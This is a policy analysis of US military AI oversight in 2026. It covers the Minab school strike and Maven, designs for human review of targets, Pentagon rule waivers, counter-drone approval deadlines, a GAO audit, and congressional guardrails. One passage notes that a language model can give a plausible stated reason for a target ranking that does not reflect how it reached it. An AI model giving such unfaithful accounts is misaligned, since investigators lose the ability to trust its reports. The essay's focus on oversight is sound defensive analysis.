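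One famous disaster apiece can't settle which service's practice is safer, and there is no count of how many engagements each got right. But the cases do show how a review step can fail. The Patriot operators confirmed an identification with little to go on except the machine's own identification. The Vincennes crew had better information but didn't use it because they were frightened and busy. A planning staff choosing targets for next week has neither problem to the same degree, so it has less excuse for relying on the system's own data.

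### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first morning of the Iran war, at least one US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, and Iranian state media reported 182. Most were children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

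The Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and it seems not to have done so by early December. Nearly everything known about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials, and much of what the public reads is one outlet's summary of another's reporting.

The best-supported finding is that the intelligence was outdated, an error people made years before Claude ranked any targets. The school stood on land that had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. A wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the school had its own website. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still coded the site as military, according to accounts of the preliminary inquiry collected by Just Security. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019, but nobody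 ever saw the analyst's note, according to The Decoder's summary of the Los Angeles Times. The New Indian Express adds that the analyst had entered it in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

Cohen reported for CNN in July, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders had bypassed alerts that the intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Sources said they did so for "expediency". The alerts were part of the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Harici, a smaller outlet that relayed the same CNN reporting, adds that a target could join a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. If this is right, human reviewers overrode the software's warnings.

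Only the third finding involves AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites a September Bloomberg report in which officials involved in the inquiry said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. This would be an error of omission, which the aircraft experiments did not test. The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming first assault, which shortened the time for checking targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

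These accounts are hard to reconcile. In one, commanders saw warnings and ignored them, while in another, staff took the absence of a warning as a good sign. Both could be true if the alerts stayed in the database and never appeared in Maven, or if senior officers saw them and junior reviewers did not. To prevent a repeat, the remedy is a better connection between the two systems in the first case and a rule about who may override an alert in the second.

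The New Indian Express concludes that the reporting does not establish that AI independently chose the school. Albergotti's sources said in March that people were to blame, and that AI might have prevented the strike, since a comparison of satellite images or an internet search would have revealed the school. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the site as a target. Such a recommendation would not mean the misidentification originated with Maven, because a system working from a list that calls the building a naval facility will treat it as one.

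AI sped up the process in which the mistake went unnoticed, and some staff may have trusted it to catch errors it could not detect. Nobody has shown publicly that it misidentified the building, and nobody knows whether the school would have survived a campaign without Maven. The list would have been just as outdated, but a slower first day might have left time for someone to check.

The inquiry has also been slow to help the people still choosing targets. Analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, normally study all available imagery and intelligence after a notable strike. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this review as of early July, and that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what its own personnel had told investigators. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace the usual review. Either way, strikes continued for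 months while only a few people knew the most useful lessons. Meanwhile, Palantir built tools to recheck the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

### Catching more errors per minute

Ten more minutes of reading would probably not have saved the school if the reviewer had read only the target file, which listed it as a naval base. Review time is scarce, so review designs should be compared by how many errors they catch per minute and how serious those errors are.

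Direct evidence on how many errors human review catches is lacking, so the figures below are invented. Suppose Maven recommends 1,000 targets in a day. Of these, 200 are close to homes, schools or other civilian buildings, and 20 of the 200 are wrong. Another 20 of the remaining 800 are wrong. Reviewers catch 10 percent of errors with a one-minute glance, 50 percent with ten minutes on the file, and 80 percent with twenty minutes on the file and an independent second source.

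| Design | Minutes | Reviewers | Errors caught, of 40 | Caught near civilians, of 20 | Caught per 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A glance at everything | 1,000 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Ten minutes on everything | 10,000 | 21 | 20 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Ten minutes near civilians, a glance elsewhere | 2,800 | 6 | 12 | 10 | 0.43 |
| A second source near civilians, a glance elsewhere | 4,800 | 10 | 18 | 16 | 0.38 |

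A glance catches many errors for the time it takes, but it is nearly worthless because it misses 18 of the 20 errors that could kill civilians. Checking more thoroughly where an error would do more harm gives the same protection near civilians as spending ten minutes on everything, in under a third of the time. Adding a second source takes another 2,000 minutes and catches six more of the worst errors. That seems well worth four more reviewers, but it assumes the second source raises the catch rate to 80 percent. If it raised the rate only to 60 percent, the same 2,000 minutes would catch two more.

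**Second sources** therefore have to be independent. Two analysts who read the same Defense Intelligence Agency record count as one source. Fresh imagery or public information would count as a second, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the Minab school. Software can do part of this checking for every target, taking almost no operator time, by comparing coordinates with current maps and passing only the conflicts to a person.

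**Sorting by consequence** has a weakness, as Minab showed. If the estimate of civilian presence comes from the same outdated database, a school recorded as a naval base may be sorted as a low-risk target and get only the one-minute review. The sorting needs a separate source of information, and any target whose imagery or file is older than a set limit should automatically get the careful review.

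**Sampling** can show whether the low-risk group is still low-risk. Reviewers might give the full twenty minutes to 50 of the 800 low-risk targets each day, picked at random. At the invented rates, they would find about one error a day in 1,000 minutes of work, fewer per minute than with any other design here. But over two weeks they would expect about 14 errors, and if they found 40, the commander would know that something had changed. Sampling leaves most of these targets unchecked, so it can't replace the check on targets near civilians.

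**Seeded errors** are recommendations known to be wrong that a headquarters plants among the real ones to measure how many its reviewers reject. With 20 a day for a week, it could estimate the reviewers' catch rate to within about eight percentage points. Checking them would take 200 minutes a day if each gets ten minutes. Planted errors would also keep reviewers expecting to find something, which might offset the complacency that accurate systems encourage. But a planted target that slipped through could become a real strike, so the software would have to block every one from reaching a strike list, and the method is safer in exercises than during a war.

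**Displays of uncertainty** add little work for the operator, but their usefulness depends heavily on what they show. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) proposes standard rules for each level of confidence. Operators could act at once on high-confidence identifications, but would review medium ones and collect more information on low ones. Kreps proposes this partly because allies now set different thresholds, so two teams with the same drone feed could respond differently, with one firing on the system's recommendation while the other waited for a person to review it.

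Common rules would help allies work together, but letting a high score replace review is risky wherever civilians are nearby. A confidence score usually reflects how well an image or record matches a category, so a system could give a high score to a record that was ten years out of date. Kreps also proposes that every recommendation carry its time, the model version and the supporting evidence. For a reviewer with one minute, the date of the newest image is probably more useful than the score. Too many warnings are also a problem. An opinion article in Military Times (2026) describes a medical machine that stopped so often, with such poorly explained errors, that its operators got used to pressing a key to continue. One operator restarted it repeatedly and unknowingly gave a patient several overdoses.

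Asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the machine's might help too. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the designs that best counter automation bias make people engage critically and verify the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Reviewers could not do this for 5,000 targets a day, but they could for the 200 near civilians. It would also keep analysts in practice. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that pilots who rarely have to take over from the autopilot may fly worse when they do, and an analyst who only approves targets could lose the ability to recognize a bad one.

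Kreps suggests a way to replace the invented numbers with real ones. In joint exercises, commanders could give several units identical inputs and compare what they do. If the inputs included planted errors and each unit used a different design from the table, the organizers could count the errors each unit caught and the minutes it took. The exercise would involve no real targets, and the staff could finish it in a few days.

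## Deadlines, waivers and refusals

Redesigning a review takes months. A defense secretary who wants AI tools sooner can move faster by waiving a rule, or by keeping it and holding the official who applies it accountable for delays. Hegseth tried both in 2026. The January AI strategy created a board that can waive rules, and a September memorandum set deadlines for approving counter-drone equipment.

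| | Waiving the rule | Changing the default |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon example | Barrier Removal Board | Counter-drone memorandum |
| What happens to the check | It disappears for that program | It stays, with a time limit |
| Who must give written reasons | Nobody, under the strategy | An official who refuses |
| If no official acts | The rule still applies | The request goes up to the secretary's office |
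| Likely way to fail | A useful check vanishes for good | Officials approve without looking |

### The Barrier Removal Board

The strategy directed Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board". The board can waive requirements not set by statute and pass other obstacles upward for immediate resolution. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth, three days after signing the strategy, called the board a "SWAT team" that could take problems to the deputy secretary. Holland & Knight note that a separate January memorandum created a CTO Action Group, also meant to clear "bureaucratic blockers", so program managers may have two bodies to turn to.

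Hegseth defends the board by arguing that moving too slowly is the larger risk. Even if he is right, that doesn't show which rules to waive. Suppose two requirements are holding up a program. Its staff must retype their security evidence into a second office's template, which takes a month and catches no problems. They must also run three weeks of trials against jamming, which could well expose a fault that would make the tool useless in combat. The board should waive the template and keep the trials, however urgent the race with China looks.

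It is also unclear how much the board may waive. Hegseth told officials to "eliminate blockers to data sharing, Authorizations to Operate (ATOs), test and evaluation" and several other things. The blocker could be whatever holds up an authorization, such as a missing form, or it could be the authorization itself. In the speech Hegseth spoke of barriers "to" these things, which favors the milder first reading. But the sentence in the strategy ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and the word "other" suggests that testing and authorization are also such policies.

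The exception for statutes protects less than it seems to. Congress wrote the information security law and created the operational test office, so the board cannot abolish either. But the AI ethics principles and Directive 3000.09, with its senior review of autonomous weapons, are department policy, and the board's power, as worded, appears to cover them. The law of war would still bind the department. Nothing public suggests that the board has tried to waive the senior review.

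There seems to be no public list of what the board has waived. In May 2026 Michael gave a House subcommittee a ten-page account of the department's technology work, *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (2026). Michael complained that "internal bureaucracy" kept promising technology from the troops, but did not mention the board or any waivers. Neither did Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, in the *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) submitted the same day. Stanley reported that the CDAO had cut the time to award one flexible type of contract from years to as little as 45 days, but dated that improvement from July 2025, six months before the strategy created the board.

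The subcommittee may have asked about the board in person, which the written testimony would not show. The waivers may be classified, or the board may have done very little. These possibilities raise different concerns, and a one-page list of the rules waived, without program names, would let outsiders tell which is true. The priority projects that the board was supposed to help are just as hard to follow. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the projects' first demonstrations and had made no statement about their status by August.

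*Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), a commentary from George Washington University's law school, makes the sharpest objection to the board. It argues that a standing power to waive rules turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception, because the people running a program can ask whether they must meet a rule instead of how to meet it. It adds that retirements, buyouts and layoffs have thinned the Pentagon's procurement staff just as the strategy asks them to use more judgment. The commentary sees this as a risk to the integrity of procurement, since an office without experienced staff has to take the program's word for which rules matter.

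In fairness, Pentagon oversight was negotiable long before 2026, as program managers already shopped for the authorizing official who asked for the least. Having a single board make the decisions could be an improvement, provided it keeps a record that others can read. Kane and Chaudhry want much stronger testing, but they also think many of the barriers the Pentagon removed were long overdue for removal. They call that work necessary but insufficient.

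Dropping useless paperwork frees time for some staff, but it takes experience to recognize which paperwork is useless, and the experienced staff are the ones leaving.

The Pentagon can write a narrow exception when it wants a rule to hold. After Hegseth banned Anthropic's products from the Pentagon, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed exemptions from the six-month phaseout only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances". According to Reuters' *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026), to qualify, a unit must be doing mission-critical work, have no viable alternative and submit a plan for reducing the risk. The January strategy sets no such conditions for the board. But strict conditions may not keep the number of requests down. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests" because vendors would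 struggle to prove that they had removed Anthropic from their supply chains.

### A clock on counter-drone approvals

The counter-drone memorandum that Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026 concerns equipment for protecting US bases and other domestic sites from drones. Much of that equipment may involve no AI, but *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes familiar delays over radio frequencies, safety reviews and authorizations to operate.

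Suppose a base commander wants a jammer that another service has already tested. Under the rules in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the approving officials must use that service's test results and clearances. They may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The lawyers should finish within ten days of getting the information they need, and a passive sensor would not go through extensive legal review. If the jammer qualifies for an interim approval, the base can use it while the officials complete the longer-term documents.

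An official who refuses must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work against small drones. If the official hasn't responded after 30 days, the commander must tell the secretary's front office. Every approval step must have an owner, a deadline and a way to escalate disputes.

Hegseth did not change the underlying standards. According to the department's announcement, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the memorandum does not change the rules for using counter-drone systems in operations or authorize compromises to safety. A request is also not approved automatically if a month passes without an answer. The commander still has no jammer on day 31, but someone is now accountable for the delay. This addresses the weakness in security authorization, where an official who asked for one more document faced no consequences for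 the extra weeks.

The January strategy has a smaller version of the same mechanism. An office that refuses a CDAO data request has to justify the refusal to Michael within seven days, and Michael can fix the problem or take it to the deputy secretary. This may be more useful than the board, because it applies to every refusal and doesn't depend on a monthly meeting.

The counter-drone scheme is harder to defend where it requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). A lost form is then recorded under the same heading as a well-founded refusal, such as one made because the jammer would interfere with aircraft at a nearby airport. If anyone later judges an office by counting these entries, careful reviewers will look slow. Separate categories for delays and reasoned refusals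 would avoid this.

### The November correction

The corrected copy that Vincent describes is dated November 5. Its footnote mentions only the removal of references to a deputy general counsel for the programs of the new portfolio manager for unmanned systems. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* gives that manager authority over counter-drone systems. In the September text, the deputy counsel was to coordinate legal help and assist with a review before fielding. In the corrected copy, the services and agencies send their finished legal reviews to the general counsel's office through the task force's legal advisor, and the line about a fielding review is gone.

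The deadlines and the duty to explain refusals seem to have survived the change. The Pentagon gave no reason for it, and it may only be a correction to an organization chart. But the reviews now pass through a lawyer attached to a task force whose spokesperson promised not to "accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". The general counsel, who is more detached, still receives the reviews and can intervene, though perhaps only after the equipment is in use.

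### Will officials approve without looking?

A deadline doesn't add reviewers. A hypothetical office gets 30 requests a month and has three reviewers who each work 20 days. A proper review takes three days, so the office has 60 days of labor for 90 days of work. If another service has already reviewed half of the systems, and checking each of those for differences takes one day, the work falls to 60 days and the office can meet the deadline without rushing reviews.

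If only five of the 30 requests are repeats, the office needs 80 days and is 20 short. It could let about seven requests a month run late and explain each to the secretary's office, cut every new review from three days to 2.2, or issue interim approvals and promise to finish the reviews later. After six months, interim approvals would leave 120 days of unfinished reviews, which is two months' work for the whole office. An official under pressure will probably avoid running late, because only that option draws the secretary's attention.

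The memorandum therefore works if most requests are repeats. That is plausible for counter-drone equipment, because many bases face the same small drones and could buy the same few systems, but much less plausible for AI in general. Thirty days is barely enough to test a new model for a targeting aid, so a similar deadline for AI tools would have to be longer for riskier uses or it would reduce testing.

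The paperwork also favors approval. A refusal needs signed reasons, while an approval apparently needs only the usual documents. Some bias toward approval is reasonable, given that officials used to suffer far more for a wrong approval than for a wrong refusal, but nobody knows how strong it should be. Asking for a short signed reason in both cases would still discourage delay without making approval the easier choice.

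Rubber-stamping would show up in the approval dates. If approvals bunched on days 28 to 30 and refusals almost vanished, someone should recheck a random sample of the systems approved late and compare their faults with those of systems approved in the second week. The task force is well placed to do this because Hegseth made it the repository for hazard assessments and approved safety measures.

Officials can also avoid missing a deadline without approving anything. The ten-day limit on legal review starts only when the lawyers have the necessary information, so a lawyer can delay it by asking for another document. The 30-day rule applies to an official who does not "respond", according to ExecutiveGov, or who does not "act", according to the department's announcement. An email asking for another form is a response, but it may not count as an action.

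The commander who requested an approval also has to complain when it is late, and may need the same official's goodwill next month. Tracking software could send the notice automatically, so the commander wouldn't have to decide whether to complain. Even then, the threat would work only if few approvals were late. The secretary's staff can chase five late approvals in a week, but if they get 200 they will probably chase none.

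"Material change" is unclear in the same way as "significant" changes in security authorization, and software makes the problem worse. The announcement bars repeat safety reviews for the same system, configuration and use. If a new software version counts as a new configuration, a jammer that gets monthly updates could need a safety review every month. If it doesn't, an update that alters how the system tells a drone from a small aircraft might get no review. A short list of changes that always count as material, including changes to target recognition, would settle most cases in advance.

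### Exceptions that never end

Interim approvals are a good idea, but they are known to remove the pressure to finish the documents once the base has its jammer. Hegseth allows approvals that are "interim, conditional or time-limited", and only the time-limited kind clearly has an end date. Even an end date may not mean much, since a six-month approval that officials renew nine times out of ten lasts five years on average.

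The board's waivers could last longer still, since the strategy does not require them to expire. A waiver with no end date effectively repeals the rule for that program without any announcement. Waivers can also reveal bad rules, but only if someone counts them. If the board had waived the same template requirement for 20 programs, it would make sense to abolish the template.

The Department of Homeland Security, a civilian department, has an even looser waiver clause. Its AI directive, in force since September 2026, prohibits uses such as improper mass surveillance and predicting people's emotional state. But the department's chief AI officer may waive any requirement, including the prohibitions, if the waiver is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*.

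Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that a rule with "its own off switch is not a rule". He pointed out that the chief AI officer can waive the prohibitions without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiry date. His remark goes a little too far, because the prohibitions still bind everyone below the chief AI officer, and an official may hesitate to waive a ban on surveillance. But the January strategy also lacks nearly all the safeguards Bowman found missing from the Homeland Security clause.

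### A waiver that can be checked

A waiver needs a named owner, because when a board decides as a group, there is no single person to ask if the tool fails. The owner should be the person who wants the waiver and will use the time it saves, usually a commander or program manager.

The owner should write down, in half a page or less, which rule the waiver covers, what harm the rule was meant to prevent, and what will guard against that harm in the meantime. If the owner can't explain the rule's purpose, they haven't yet shown that the program can operate without it.

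The waiver should expire on a date or at an event, such as the end of a trial. No base should lose its defenses because a form is late, so units that already have the tool could keep it for a short grace period after expiry, while no new unit could get it. A second renewal should need a more senior signature than the first, to make the nine-in-ten habit harder to keep up.

Someone independent should read it, but the Pentagon's current structure makes this difficult. By Michael's account, the under secretary's office now oversees the CDAO, the Defense Innovation Unit and the center that manages test resources. The under secretary is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. The people who ask for waivers and the board that grants them therefore often answer to the same person. The CDAO's understaffed Responsible AI Division is also under Michael.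 The operational test office or the general counsel would be a better reader, with outside auditors checking a sample later.

Review by an independent reader could easily add another delay. To prevent that, the waiver could take effect as soon as the owner signs it. The reader would receive a copy and have two weeks to object. Any objection would go to the deputy secretary; otherwise, the waiver would stay in force until it expired. This applies the counter-drone memorandum's best idea to the person reviewing the waiver. If the tool's first use could kill someone, however, the reader should answer before the tool goes out.

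Finally, some rules should never be waived. A rule should qualify if a failure would do irreversible harm to people who had no say in the decision. This should apply even to rules that Congress didn't write, since several of the checks that protect civilians are only department policy. Legal review of a new weapon and positive identification before a strike would both qualify. Security controls that protect everyone else on a shared network probably would too, because one program's owner cannot accept a risk on behalf of the others.

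Senator Elissa Slotkin's proposed AI Guardrails Act offers a compromise for the hardest cases, in response to the objection that a fixed list will be wrong in some emergency. According to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would ban AI control of nuclear launches outright. It would prohibit autonomous lethal force without strict human oversight and a written waiver from the secretary of defense, who could not delegate the decision. Congress would get an unclassified notice within five days, though the important details could be in a classified annex.

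For certain waivers, the secretary would also need evidence that the AI makes no more errors than people do. This standard is sensible but hard to meet while so few human errors are recorded. The bill has not advanced since Slotkin introduced it in March.

For example, a brigade might want a new version of its targeting aid before the trials against jamming are finished. A good waiver would take the staff an afternoon to write. The brigade commander would sign it and explain that the old version misses a new type of launcher. Until the trials end, analysts would check every recommendation against imagery from a second source. The waiver would cover only that brigade and lapse after 60 days or when the trials finish, whichever comes first. The test office would read it before the software is released, because a strike on the wrong target can't be undone. The legal review and positive identification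 would still be required.

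## Outside oversight by auditors, Congress and suppliers

The officials who request, grant and review waivers all work for the defense secretary, but auditors, members of Congress and the companies that sell AI models do not. Auditors can publish awkward findings, Congress can write rules that the secretary cannot waive, and suppliers can refuse to provide a tool for uses they consider unsafe. However, all three know less about operations than insiders do, and they often learn of a problem long after it started. Most of the work their oversight creates falls to headquarters rather than the unit using the tool, though units are affected when headquarters has too few people to do it.

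### The October 2026 audit

GAO published its audit of Responsible AI on October 14, 2026, after two years of work. It surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The answers therefore predate Hegseth's AI strategy by about five months. GAO cautions that ten cases cannot show how common a problem is across the department.

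| Subject | What the ten said |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four said their project had none |
| An oversight body | Nine had one in their guidance or had started to create one |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to put them in their guidance |
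| Shared tools and good practices | Six said these would help them apply the tenets |

The third and fourth rows show that nearly every component had an oversight body or was creating one, but four projects had no requirement based on the tenets for such a body to enforce. A contractor builds what the requirements specify, so if they leave out monitoring, a board that asks for it later will have to pay for a change. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR in a report KJZZ carried that the 2021 memo containing the tenets was "not a department instruction", though people building AI tools understood that it mattered.

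GAO's figure of 378 AI uses is probably too low. CDAO officials told the auditors they were still collecting information and expected the true total to be higher. Nobody can put a use in the right risk tier if headquarters doesn't know it exists.

The department had also fallen behind on its own plan. CDAO records from April 2026 listed 29 of the Responsible AI Pathway's 64 lines of effort as incomplete, almost four years after the department adopted it. The count alone is a poor measure of the damage, since an unfinished training course matters less than an unfinished testing tool.

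### Help that units could not get

A 2023 memo authorized the ten posts in the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist, but seven were still empty in February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the CDAO restructured following its August 2025 move under the office of the under secretary for research and engineering.

If each person works 1,800 hours a year and only advises programs, three people can give each of the 378 reported uses about 14 hours, and ten people could give each about 48. Even 48 hours is little for a targeting tool, but a chatbot for personnel forms may need only an hour.

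The Responsible AI Working Council, where the services and agencies are supposed to share information, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said the gap was due to other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration would have eased problems they had during the gap. The Air Force was building its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out how others had built theirs. The Joint Staff struggled to coordinate work under the Pathway. A Marine Corps respondent reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where many of the riskier uses are.

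These complaints differ from those about security authorization because the components wanted more help from the oversight office. Without it, each had to work out for itself what the rules meant. GAO warned that the shortfalls in staff and coordination could slow the fielding of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. That is a reasonable inference, though nobody measured the delay. The survey also took place in the last weeks of the gap in the council's meetings, when respondents were most likely to miss it. The council has met since, so the demand for shared resources may have eased.

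Cutting an oversight office can therefore leave the oversight and its rules in place while removing the people who could have told units which rules applied. Filling seven posts would cost very little compared with what the department spends on AI, and it is one of the few changes that people who want faster adoption and people who want more safety could both support.

GAO cannot make the department carry out its recommendations, and even those the department accepts can evidently wait for years. GAO recommended filling the staffing gap and giving the council a charter that sets its duties and how often it meets. The Pentagon agreed to both by email but had carried out neither by October 22. Legis1 reports that 1,567 GAO recommendations to the department were open in the summer of 2026, 53 of them in the highest-priority group. Over the previous year, the department had carried out 17 priority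 recommendations, and GAO had dropped the priority label from another 16.

A unit can still learn things from an audit that it would not learn otherwise. A separate GAO review, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, recommended that the Pentagon and three civilian agencies require their staff to collect lessons from AI purchases. A program manager who buys a tool today may be repeating another office's mistake.

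### NSPM-11 and its critics

According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a legal research institute's commentary on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, NSPM-11 gave the defense secretary and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update procurement so that they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. It also called for assurance and respect for the chain of command.

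The case for the memorandum is that speed and assurance can support each other. Buying from several vendors reduces the damage when one fails or falls out with the department, and reviewing Directive 3000.09 every year might keep the autonomous weapons rules from falling behind the technology. The administration also has evidence for its complaint about bureaucracy, since security authorization takes a long time.

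Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, criticized the administration's approach in a letter of September 21. Military Times quotes their "growing concern" that agencies had put adoption and experimentation ahead of "effective governance". That concern is about how agencies have behaved, so a memorandum that praises testing does not address it. The department has agreed with GAO that it needs more Responsible AI staff, but has said that it probably won't hire them.

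NSPM-11 is also easy to undo. Trump used it to rescind Biden's 2024 memorandum, and the next president could rescind NSPM-11 the same way. A commander planning a five-year program has some reason to prefer rules in a statute, even strict ones, because they are less likely to change halfway through.

### What Congress already requires

Congress has been adding small reporting requirements on autonomous weapons that place almost no burden on units. The fiscal 2024 defense law requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, so their members should learn of a new version even if the public does not. The fiscal 2025 law added annual reports, through 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed.

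The directive lets the deputy secretary waive its senior review when there is an "urgent military need". Under the 2026 law, the department must notify the committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration in unclassified form. The notice is a page or two and comes after the decision, so it doesn't delay the program. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a waiver can outlast its expected duration without any further notice. They would require an update whenever that happens, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

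Another section of the 2026 law requires the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefit of reducing security risks when it writes security requirements for AI contractors. Nobody has to make this comparison in an ordinary security authorization. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the department will make it carefully, because Hegseth has already declared in his strategy which side outweighs the other.

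The same law requires a standard framework for assessing AI models, with levels based on the risk of the use. The framework isn't due until June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems aren't due until January 2028, when today's models will be several generations old. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. That would include GenAI.mil and Maven but exclude a tool that 40 planners use to choose targets, even though such a tool could do far more harm than most office software. A threshold based on both the number of users and the risk level would add few systems and cover the ones that matter most.

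Congress has also created an AI steering committee, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to prepare for much more capable AI. It must report by January 31, 2027, but the law gives it no staff or budget, and by the end of June no public document showed that it existed. Its members could easily delegate the report to the overstretched offices that GAO described.

### The Senate's framework for 2027

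In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote a much fuller set of rules into its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by Reed and Coons. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so its sponsors evidently do not think the rules will slow adoption.

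The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It would also turn the senior review in Directive 3000.09 from policy into law, which would presumably put it outside the Barrier Removal Board's authority.

| Senate requirement | What it would ask of a program or unit |
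|---|---|
| Operators can supervise the system, step in and stop it | Controls that designers include from the start, and practice in using them |
| The system keeps the data and logic behind target selection | Storage, and a log that software fills in |
| The test office checks it against an enemy that adapts | Time on a test range, and possibly a wait for testers |
| Failures, unintended behavior and near misses go into a repository | A report each time |
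| AI never decides to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Nothing, for almost every unit |

The duty in the third row could cause the most delay. The committee would give it to the operational test office, which lost about half its staff in 2025. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress creates the duty without funding it, programs will wait for testers as they now wait for authorizing officials.

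Keeping records of target selection should take little effort because software can write them. Recording the "logic" is harder, since a language model can write a plausible reason for ranking a target that doesn't reflect how it arrived at the ranking. An investigator would learn more from the model version, the records it used, their dates, and any change the human reviewer made.

The nuclear provision has few drawbacks and removes a catastrophic possibility, but it is narrow. The committee left out a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which is in a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, so an AI system could still recommend what to hit.

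### An incident repository that units would use

The repository is the most promising part of the draft for units, because through it one headquarters could learn of a fault that another has already found. Suppose ten headquarters use the same targeting aid, and each catches it treating old imagery as current five times a year. Five cases look like bad luck to a single headquarters, but all fifty together in the repository would look like a defect. At 15 minutes a report, each headquarters would spend 75 minutes a year on reporting.

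The reporting workload depends heavily on what counts as a near miss. If a headquarters processes 5,000 targets a day and reviewers reject 2 percent of them, a 15-minute report on each rejection would take 25 hours of work a day, or about three people working full time. Software should therefore record routine rejections automatically, and reviewers should only have to click once to give the reason. People should write reports only about errors that got past a reviewer or nearly led to an attack on civilians or friendly forces.

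People must also be willing to report. An officer who admits that the staff almost struck a school may expect an investigation. Civil aviation handles this by having NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collect their reports of near misses. A military version could protect honest reports of mistakes while leaving deliberate violations open to punishment. The repository must also connect to the tools people use. The analyst's note about the Minab school did not reach anyone who was choosing targets, and a report in a repository that nobody consulted would not reach them either.

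In the House version, the Armed Services Committee included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities alongside its framework for deploying new models quickly. To establish accountability for force, the text would have the department write procedures identifying which commanders or operators authorize, supervise and end the use of an AI-enabled system. It gives the department a year to update its policy and leaves more of the substance to the Pentagon than the Senate version does. A one-page list of named people would also help a unit by showing its members whom to call when a tool malfunctions.

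The bill is not yet law. House and Senate negotiators were still working on a joint text in November (Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*). In early December senators were still asking for changes, though these concerned military cooperation with Israel, not AI (Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*). The human-judgment rules, the repository and the nuclear ban could all change or disappear. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress adopts detailed rules, it should make them expire after one or two years, so that members have to review how they worked.

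Pressure from Congress will probably grow. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027, and incoming committee chairs have promised investigations of AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House and work with it when Congress asks about their government work (Defense Daily, *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*). Investigations rarely delay a tool directly, but responding to them takes time from the people who also handle approvals.

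### Limits set by suppliers

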